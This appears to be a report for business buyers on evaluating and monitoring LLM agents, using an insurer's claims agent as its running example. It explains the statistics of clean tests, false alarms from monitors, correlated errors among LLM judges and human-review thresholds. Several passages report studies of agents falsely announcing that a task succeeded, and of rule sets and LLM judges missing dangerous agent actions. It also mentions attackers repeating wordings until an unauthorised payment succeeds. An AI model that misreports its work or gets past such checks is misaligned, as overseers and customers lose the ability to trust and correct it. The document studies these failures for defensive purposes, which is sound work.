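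The teams also often waited a long time to learn whether an answer was right. Programming is an exception, because an agent's code can be compiled and run against tests within minutes. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from health insurers, learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. Without quick feedback, a team can't build up the record of errors it needs to estimate a failure rate.

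Teams also limited what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 used structured workflows, in which people define the sequence of tasks beforehand. An agent for insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where automatic checks examined their changes before release. Many teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because upgrading could break the agent's workflow.

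The approach makes sense for a buyer that cannot yet test well, but it only reduces the harm from some failures. If the insurer's agent had read-only access, it could not make an unauthorised payment, but it could still wrongly tell a customer that the policy covered a hire car. Where a person approves each reply, protection depends on how often that person spots the error, which Pan and colleagues did not measure. Teams also kept the number of steps low to get faster responses, so not all the limits were meant as safeguards.

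The study looked for working systems, so teams that had abandoned an agent are largely missing from it. The researchers recruited survey respondents through professional networks and through events and courses linked to Berkeley. They advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, and limits on autonomy may have loosened. Such limits remained in July 2026, when PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its research restricted agents to looking up information.

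### What people mean by monitoring

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems, both predictive and generative. The team, based mainly at Monash University in Australia, recruited 63 respondents through social media and direct messages and paid the other 28 through a research platform. Most respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

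Of the 91 respondents, 77% said they monitored their live systems, including 47% who used automated tools, 19% who checked manually and 9% who relied on user feedback. The survey counted this last group as monitoring even though users find the failures first. It also counted respondents rather than models, so someone who monitored one model out of five could truthfully say yes. A 2024 survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, summarised by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in production were not monitored at all.

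Respondents most often monitored accuracy, response time, use of computing resources, and drift. They monitored fairness and privacy far less. Of the problems they had in live systems, 38% concerned the quality of the model's outputs, 25% slow responses, and 14% infrastructure, such as servers that could not cope with peak demand. Security and privacy violations made up 11%, and fairness violations 8%. These shares partly reflect what people monitor, since slow responses are much easier to notice than unequal treatment.

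About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in live use, compared with roughly half of those who did not monitor. People who monitor probably see more of what goes wrong, and some may have started after a failure. A vendor that reports no incidents may not be looking for them, so a buyer should ask how it would detect one.

About 40% of respondents took at least three days to find and fix a problem. In three days, the insurer's agent would handle about 10,000 cases. Naveed and colleagues asked for one figure covering both detection and repair, so their results cannot show whether a better monitor or a faster repair team would save more time.

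Only about a third of respondents described difficulties with monitoring. They complained most about the extra work, including false alarms that wore people down, and about setting up the tools, especially choosing alert thresholds. When asked what should improve, they most often chose automatic setup of monitors and better monitoring of model performance. Some who worked with generative AI checked outputs manually because they could not find suitable automated tools. Buyers who plan to start monitoring after release should budget staff time for it.

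The word "monitoring" also covers very different practices in larger companies. In a June 2026 survey described in VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, 23% of enterprises ran real-time quality checks on their live agents' answers. Another 51% monitored only system health, such as uptime and request logs. In another survey, 56% of IT professionals could not measure the quality of their agents' output (Pogorelec, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, October 2026).

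### Did companies become more cautious in August 2026?

VentureBeat, a technology publication, has also surveyed how far companies let automated tests replace human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 56% of firms with autonomous agents let some changes to live systems go ahead based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year. The share had been 75% a month earlier.

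The August figure covers only firms that use autonomous agents. It combines the 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were building towards it. The two groups make up 47% of all 140 respondents. The changes are new code or system settings, so a firm could answer yes and still require a person to approve every payment its agent makes.

The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence, a consultancy. Plumb notes that people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of August's. That difference does not explain the fall, which also appears within this group, from 88% to 61%. But the group is small and would have included only about 48 people in July, before excluding those whose firms had no agents.

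The share of respondents expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% in a month. Plumb concludes that there was a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations, but the surveys cannot show that because they drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members. The increase is statistically significant, but the significance test assumes random samples. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose over the same month, from 31% to 59%. Large companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the August respondents were probably different kinds of firms from the earlier ones.

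The June survey gives another reason for doubt. Machine Learning Times, which republished the results, reported that two-thirds of enterprises allowed such changes or were working towards them. If that share has the same base as the later ones, it rose in July before falling in August. VentureBeat drew no month-to-month trend from the June results because they came from a single survey. The 56% roughly describes the firms that answered in August, but the 19-point fall is weak evidence that companies in general changed their minds.

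The wording of a question can change the answer much more than that. Fortune (2025) described a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by two technology vendors. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported on research by Caylent, a cloud services company. Both studies concerned trust in agents that act on their own.

| Source | Who answered | What they agreed to | Share |
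|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Business and technology leaders, July 2025 | They fully trust agents to run core business processes autonomously | 6% |
| Plumb | Firms with autonomous agents, August 2026 | They allow some production changes on automated evaluation alone, or plan to within a year | 56% |
| Redmond Channel Partner | Enterprise leaders, 2026 | They would allow agents to make production changes autonomously under specific conditions | 98% |

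A cautious manager could honestly give all three answers. The 98% includes anyone who can imagine safeguards strong enough to make a production change acceptable, while a single reservation is enough to keep someone out of the 6%. The sponsors sell automation or cloud services and have an interest in the results, but the question wording alone could produce most of the gap.

### Failures that passed the tests

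The VentureBeat surveys come closest to measuring whether testing works. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that, in the past 12 months, an agent or LLM feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. In July, as Renascence reported, 49% of respondents reported such a failure, and 24% said it had happened more than once. Even allowing for self-selection, so many reports make it unsafe to release a system solely because it passed its tests. In June, respondents most often named poor alignment with real-world outcomes as the biggest weakness of their evaluations.

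These percentages count firms with at least one known miss, so they don't show what share of failures testing catches. A firm whose tests stopped 99 faulty releases and missed one gives the same answer as one whose tests stopped none. A firm with 50 agents also has more chances to experience a failure than a firm with one. Firms can report only the misses they notice, so better monitoring can make a firm's testing look worse.

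Rollbacks are just as hard to interpret. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* covers a survey by Sinch, which sells customer communications software. A company may roll back an agent because a monitor caught a fault early, customers complained for months, or the agent cost too much. A high rollback rate could therefore be a sign of effective safeguards or of poor testing before release.

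The insurer can get better evidence by asking the vendor's existing customers about the last 20 failures they confirmed: who or what noticed each one, how long after it began, and how many people it had affected by then. The answers would leave out failures that nobody noticed, but they would show whether the vendor's monitors usually find problems before customers do. The percentage of firms that say they "monitor" can't show that.

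## Statistical theory: what a test or a monitor can show

In VentureBeat's August survey, most firms that test their agents said an agent had passed its tests and then failed customers. Careful testing can't prevent all such failures, because a test covers a few hundred cases and the insurer's agent then handles 100,000 a month. Statistical theory gives the highest failure rate consistent with a test that finds no failures, and how many false alarms to expect for each real failure a monitor catches.

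### What a clean test supports

Suppose the insurer runs n test cases and the agent gets every one right. If the agent's true failure rate is p, each case has a probability of 1 − p of passing. If the cases are also independent, so that the result of one does not help to predict another, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

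(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

With 299 clean cases, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a month. To say that it is below 0.1%, or at most 100 failures a month, the insurer needs about 2,995 clean cases. The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 cases less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe before the test.

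*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the exact form of this limit for a system of LLM judges, and that form also covers tests in which some cases fail. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the insurer needs 473 cases if one fails and 628 if two do. It has to fix the number of cases and the number of failures it will allow in advance. If it keeps adding cases after each failure until the result looks acceptable, the risk of passing a bad agent rises above 5%.

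A small, strict test can also reject good systems. An agent that fails on 0.1% of cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of passing the 299-case test and a 97% chance of passing the 628-case test, which allows up to two failures. The larger test costs about twice as much but is much fairer to a good vendor.

### How the limit breaks

The calculation is easy, but finding suitable test cases is harder. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the engineering term "operational profile" for the mix of requests and conditions in real use. In an example from earlier work, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, that user would see about 84% accuracy. With the opposite mix, accuracy would be about 62%. An insurer that takes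 its test cases from a quiet summer month learns little about how the system will perform in the week after a storm.

An average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If only 30 of the 299 cases came from customers who write in imperfect English, finding no failures would not rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5% for them.

Near-copies add less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the insurer makes 300 cases by rewording each of 30 real claims in ten ways. If the agent misreads one version, it will probably misread others. If the results of m cases have an average correlation of ρ, they give about as much evidence as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, each group of ten is equivalent to 1.8 independent cases and the whole set to about 55, so the limit is around 5.5% instead of 1%.

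Reused test cases are worse evidence because someone has already repaired the system to pass them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a set of rules for blocking dangerous agent actions. The rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection that developers had used to find and fill gaps in them, but 52.9% in a new collection from areas such as cloud security. The first result was a poor predictor of the second, though reuse explains only part of the difference because the new cases also covered subjects for which nobody had designed the rules.

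Marking errors also raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the people or LLM judge marking the test notice only 80% of failures, 299 cases with no recorded failures support the claim that the true failure rate is below 1.25%.

None of this applies to attackers, because they choose their messages rather than sending them at random. Someone who wants an unauthorised payment can try many wordings until one works and then reuse it, so a weakness that affects one message in a million could let every later attempt succeed.

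Tests meant to find faults give poor estimates of how often a system fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults a red team finds is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate.

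Testers can combine the two purposes through importance sampling, which means testing risky cases more often than they occur in use and then weighting the results to match real frequencies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this method to language models on tests so easy for them that they may fail as rarely as once in 100,000 attempts. An insurer's weights would be only as accurate as its knowledge of how often each kind of message arrives.

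### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of cases, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and falsely flags 2% of the other cases. Of 100,000 cases, 500 are failures, and the monitor catches 450 and misses 50. It also raises 1,990 false alarms on the other 99,500 cases. Only 450 of the 2,440 alerts, or about 18%, are real failures.

| Change to the example | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
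|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Detection rate rises to 99% | 495 | 5 | 1,990 | 20% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 450 | 50 | 199 | 69% |
| The agent improves and fails on only 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |

At ten minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 400 hours a month checking alerts, the work of nearly three full-time staff, and would find nothing wrong about four times out of five. If they became careless and approved a fifth of the real failures flagged to them, the insurer would stop 360 of the 500 failures, even though the monitor still detected 90% of them. Improving the agent makes false alarms a larger share of alerts, because real failures become rarer while good cases set off almost as many false alarms as before.

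Published checking tools show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were false, only 4% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1, an older model, would be correct. With 1–2% of references false, even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each false reference it caught. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in an outside evaluation, the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

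A buyer should therefore ask how common failures were in the vendor's test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that announce success when they have not completed the task. When reviewers checked the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, a simple statistical detector caught 72% of these false successes, compared with 13% for the best LLM judge. Half of the runs the detector flagged were false successes. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of all runs in the test were false successes. If the rate were 0.5%, as in the insurer's case, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that only about 6% of flagged runs were false successes.

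The 50 missed failures are also hard to count because they are scattered among 97,560 cases that raised no alarm. A reviewer who checks 300 of those cases at random has an 86% chance of finding none of the failures, and would need to check about 5,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For this reason, companies often don't know a monitor's detection rate in live use, even if they review some unflagged cases every month.

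### What a second layer adds

Vendors often answer doubts about one filter by adding another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Two filters that each catch 80% of failures would then together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But the second filter can only catch failures the first missed, and those may be hard for both. If it catches 40% of them, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. For the insurer, that is 60 missed failures a month instead of 20.

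False alarms add up as well. If five filters each wrongly block 2% of good replies and their errors are independent, together they block about 9.6%, or more than 9,500 replies a month. If they all wrongly blocked the same replies, the total would stay at 2%, but such similar filters would probably also miss the same failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and a second program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke to each other.

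Yang measured how often different safeguards missed the same cases, using 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Adding more rules cut the rule set's own misses by about a fifth, but the new rules blocked none of the actions missed by any group of three judges.

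These counts include referrals to a human as catches. Counting referrals as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so a buyer comparing filters should decide how to count them before seeing the results. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies gives less protection than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among failing models. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's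 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

The formula for near-copies among test cases also applies to judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted a judgment as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two answers, where it was much more accurate.

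Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small open models to a group of leading ones roughly doubled the number of independent votes but did not always improve the verdict. A mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

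Buyers who want models that are less likely to fail together may be able to use a better guide than the vendor's name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured the similarity of two models' answers by how well they compress together, since similar patterns take less space. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was 48% smaller than for the most similar pairs.

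For the insurer's payments, a rule that compares the amount with the policy limit is likely to add more protection than a second LLM asked whether the payment looks right. The insurer should also ask the vendor to run all its filters on the same cases and report how many failures got past all of them, because the insurer cannot calculate that number from separate scores for each filter.

### Ground truth that is late, partial or altered

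Every rate so far depends on knowing which cases were failures, and in live use that may take a long time to find out. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. If the insurer takes three months to learn whether a refusal was right, the agent will have handled another 300,000 cases by then.

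In some cases, the correct answer is never known. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a lender, which sees repayment only from applicants it accepted, and a court, which sees reoffending only among people it released on bail. Similarly, some of the insurer's customers appeal against a wrong refusal and others give up, so the share of refusals overturned on appeal is not the share that were wrong.

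The system can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a model marks 100 claims as likely to end in a formal complaint, and 60 would do so if nobody intervened. Claims handlers phone all 100 customers and settle 40 of the 60 disputes. Only 20 customers complain, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 60%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this problem in medicine, where a correct warning looks false if treatment succeeds, and the bias grows as treatment becomes more effective. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), ignoring the problem can cause false alarms about the model's performance, and a real decline may be discovered later if staff trust the model too much.

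One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random sample of cases, which shows what happens without it. In a hospital, patients in the sample may miss a useful warning, so the method becomes harder to justify once the model is standard care. The insurer has an easier option for its agent. Each month, claims handlers could decide 1,000 random cases without seeing the agent's reply. Their decisions would provide a prompt answer for every kind of case, though that answer is a judgement rather than the final outcome. If they found five failures, the true rate could be from about 0.16% to 1.2%. A monthly sample of this size would reveal a collapse in quality but could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

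### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Because ground truth is slow to arrive, many monitors track changes in the inputs instead. If roof claims double after a storm, such a monitor raises an alert, but no customer is worse off if the agent handles roof claims as well as any others. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a set tolerance, which is more useful for buyers than flagging any change in the inputs.

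An agent can also start failing when customers' messages have not changed, which is more dangerous than harmless drift. After a model update, it may start misreading dates even though neither the messages nor the policies have drifted. A change in policy wording is drift, but it can leave the messages unchanged. A monitor that watches only the messages cannot detect either problem.

Solozobov tested this limit by adding artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions. Monitors that did not use the true outcomes detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed the change in which the same inputs had different correct answers. A better algorithm using the same data could not have caught it, because the change did not affect those data.

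Some methods try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on known cases. If the model can do both easily, the new batch probably differs from the data it handles well. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The mathematical guarantee of detection covers only severe shifts.

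*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that nobody monitors for from those that no available signal could reveal. A buyer can catch the first kind by adding a check, such as comparing replies with the current policy text. Catching the second kind requires new information, usually a person's judgement of the case. An input monitor can still help decide when to ask for that judgement. After the storm alert, the insurer could ask handlers to check 300 roof claims that week instead of waiting for the monthly sample.

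### How much reliability testing can prove

Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing soon becomes impractical as a way to demonstrate very high reliability. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Aircraft rules at the time required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An even chance of running that long without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

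Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one system studied, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. A good record in earlier projects gives only limited further assurance. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12. This limits what a buyer can conclude from a vendor's process certificate.

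Few business systems need the reliability of an aircraft, but vendors make comparable promises. To support a claim that the agent discloses another customer's data in fewer than one conversation in a million, the insurer would need about three million conversations without such a disclosure, or 30 months of its traffic. A vendor could simulate them faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing allows much longer tests, but noted that one must then ask whether the test and its marking are trustworthy. They also said their work does not set one numerical limit for all software, since a simple program may justify a much stronger claim than a complex one.

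Their answer in 1993 was to design the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines did this by never assuming that safety software had a failure probability lower than one in 10,000, which meant adding separate protection. *Design for Validation* similarly recommends that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

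For the claims agent, this means limiting how much damage a failure can do and making it possible to undo. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and ordinary code outside the LLM blocks any payment above $500. If a test of 299 representative payments finds no errors, it supports an error rate below 1%, or at most 100 wrong payments and $50,000 lost a month. An insurer that can bear that loss need not prove that the agent almost never errs. If the insurer also holds each payment for a day, and its checks recover 80% of the wrong ones, the loss falls to at most $10,000. The insurer must still prove that the cap works, but a short rule is much easier to inspect and test than a language model.

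Zhao applies the same idea to the wording of a requirement. In an example about billing disputes, the service cannot change accounts, and the buyer accepts it only if the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. A test of 119 conversations with no serious failures would be enough. But Zhao's threshold is only an illustration, and at the insurer's volume it would allow up to 2,500 serious failures a month. Restricting a test to serious failures makes sense only if the pass mark gets stricter as the harm increases.

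Some harm has no cap, because the insurer cannot recall another customer's medical details once the agent has sent them. It would do better to keep those records out of the agent's reach than to rely on a test. Attackers can make many payments just below $500, so the insurer also needs limits per customer and per day. A one-day hold helps only with errors that someone can recognise within a day, not with a mistaken payment that comes to light in a dispute three months later.

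## Tests before release: acceptance tests, red teaming and outside testers

The insurer can check a payment cap in an afternoon. The agent's replies are harder to check, because a reply can be wrong in many ways and no vendor's test set contains this insurer's policies or customers. So the insurer needs its own acceptance test, and it has to make most of the important decisions about it before the agent answers any cases.

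### Building the insurer's acceptance test

The insurer could draw real claims at random from each of the past 12 months, so the sample covers the storm season as well as quiet weeks. It could add more claims from small groups, such as customers who write in imperfect English, and report those results separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

Each case should contain only what the insurer knew when the customer's message arrived. A closed claim file also holds the plumber's report and the settlement letter, which reveal the answer. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) measured this effect in emergency medicine. Language models diagnosed patients 11 to 20 percentage points more accurately from benchmark-style case descriptions than from a reconstruction of what staff had documented when the patient arrived. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not eliminate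 the gap. The study used one data source, 50 common emergency categories and open models, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, rebuilding each case from dated records would be better than deleting the decision from the finished file.

Two experienced claims handlers then decide every case separately, and a third settles their disagreements. If the first two often disagree about one type of claim, the insurer's rules for it are probably unclear, and no agent can score well on those claims.

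The insurer also has to define success. For the claims agent, a correct decision is only part of it:

| Part of success | The agent passes if | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | It reaches the decision and amount that the handlers agreed on | Code |
| Procedure | It opened the right customer's file and checked the dates before deciding | Code that reads the log |
| Evidence | Every policy term in the reply appears in that customer's policy | LLM judge, with handlers checking a sample |
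| Policy | It stayed within its payment limit, disclosed nobody else's data and handed over cases it may not decide | Code, with handlers for unclear cases |

A case should count as a success only if the agent passes all four parts, but scoring each part separately shows what needs repair. The insurer should also count unnecessary handovers, since an agent that sent every difficult message to a handler would make few mistakes but save little work.

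An ordinary sample can hide unequal treatment, because different customers have different claims. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a case study of the recruitment site JobStreet, describes a more direct test. The testers created about 5,000 profiles of invented job candidates, changing details such as race, gender or university prestige while keeping everything else the same, and compared the system's assessments. The insurer could submit the same burst-pipe claim in fluent and imperfect English and count how often the decision changes.

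An LLM may answer the same message differently each time, so the insurer should run each claim more than once. Suppose two agents each give the right reply 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of claims while the other has a one in ten chance of failing on any claim. If each claim is run five times, the first agent gets all five replies right on 90% of claims and the second on only about 59%. The first agent's failures may come from a single fault that the vendor can find, such as a policy document it cannot read, whereas the second is unreliable on every claim. Repeated runs do not add independent cases, so 300 claims run five times still count as a sample of 300.

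The insurer sets a pass mark for each kind of failure before anyone sees the results. To be 95% confident that the rate of minor errors is below 3%, it can allow at most ten in a test of 600 claims. If it finds no serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, it can be 95% confident under the 3/n rule that their rate is below 0.5%. That could still mean up to 500 serious errors a month, so passing the test does not justify removing the payment cap. The insurer should also decide in advance whether a failed test leads to rejection, repair, or a narrower release in which the agent only reports the status of claims.

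The vendor can tune the agent on a separate set of claims, but the insurer keeps the 600 to itself and uses them only once. If the agent fails and the vendor repairs it, the insurer needs new claims for the next test. The test record should name the version of the model, its instructions, tools, filters and documents, and any LLM judge, because the result applies only to that combination.

### Grading with a language model

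Running 600 claims five times produces 3,000 replies. At five minutes each, handlers would need 250 hours to mark them, so most buyers will want an LLM judge to mark some of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used one. In the 13 studies with comparable figures, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

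Simple agreement can be very misleading when failures are rare. If an agent is wrong in 2% of its replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with the handlers 98% of the time and catches nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each passes an answer. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge and a human reviewer agreed on 89.5% of 200 marks. Chance agreement would have been about 66%, so kappa was 0.69. Kappa was 0.64 between the judge and a second human reviewer, and 0.82 between the two humans. Most of the judge's errors were too lenient. *BLUEX v2* describes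 leniency as the better direction of error for ranking models, but it is worse for a buyer because it hides failures.

A model judge's agreement with human graders also varies by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models grade replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single model. The majority vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. An insurer that validated only its judge's overall verdict might not notice that the judge was good at spotting missing disclaimers but poor at spotting invented policy terms.

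Narrow questions seem to help judges grade reliably. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with grading notes checked small subgoals of airline and other service tasks, and agreement (kappa) was 0.84 to 0.92. But the check covered only 73 subgoals from 20 tasks, and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

A judge that works on human writing may fail on an agent's. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, gave almost the same average mark as human reviewers, and their pass-or-fail decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.60. The researchers also applied a stricter test of whether the judge could replace a human grader, using one expert's marks as the reference. It passed on human answers but failed on those written by language models, which are the only kind the insurer's judge would grade.

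To validate its own judge, the insurer could collect 400 of the agent's replies, including at least 100 that handlers know to be wrong. Two handlers mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The insurer uses half of the replies to adjust the judge's instructions and the other half to measure the judge's detection rate and false alarm rate for each criterion. It also checks how often the two handlers agree, because the choice of human reference can change the result. One judge in the review by Li and colleagues scored 83% when compared with any expert but 51% when compared with the majority.

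With those two rates, the insurer can correct the judge's count. If the judge flags a share f of replies, with detection rate d and false alarm rate a, the estimated failure rate is (f − a) / (d − a). For example, if the judge flags 5% of replies, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies, the estimated failure rate is about 3.8%. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the 100 wrong replies resemble the agent's real failures. If staff created them by inserting obvious mistakes, the judge will probably miss a larger share of the mistakes the agent makes itself.

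### How much human review a target needs

An acceptance test that scores only the agent leaves out the handlers who will review some of its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for testing the agent and its reviewers together. Most of the paper's authors work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and businesses.

Suppose the agent handles a share c of cases alone and succeeds on a share a of them, while reviewers succeed on a share h of the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

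R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. Sending more cases to review raises this cost, but it improves reliability only if reviewers do better on those cases than the agent would have.

The buyer first runs the agent on a set of cases and marks the results. It then uses some of those cases to compare rules for deciding which results a person should review, and chooses the cheapest rule that meets its reliability target. Finally, it applies that rule, unchanged, to the held-out cases. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence limit on reliability reaches the target, so an average just above the target is not enough.

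Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test set built largely by the same team. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard, gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a set confidence threshold go to a clinician. The researchers used 375 of the audits to choose each system's threshold and the other 375 to test it, with a reliability target of 76%.

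| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

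GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by one case out of 375, yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. The exact gap in review depends on the available thresholds, which can't be finely adjusted when a system outputs only a few confidence levels. Both systems also exceeded the target. To reach an estimated 80% on the held-out cases, Sonnet 5 would have needed 12.0% review and GPT-5.4 29.3%, so the finding that GPT-5.4 needs more review is more reliable than the size of the gap.

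When the researchers chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases, 95% of the resulting rules qualified on the held-out half, across all the targets they tried. Without that margin, only 46% did. If a buyer tunes a review rule and reports its score on the same cases, the rule will often do worse on new cases, even ones from the same hospital records.

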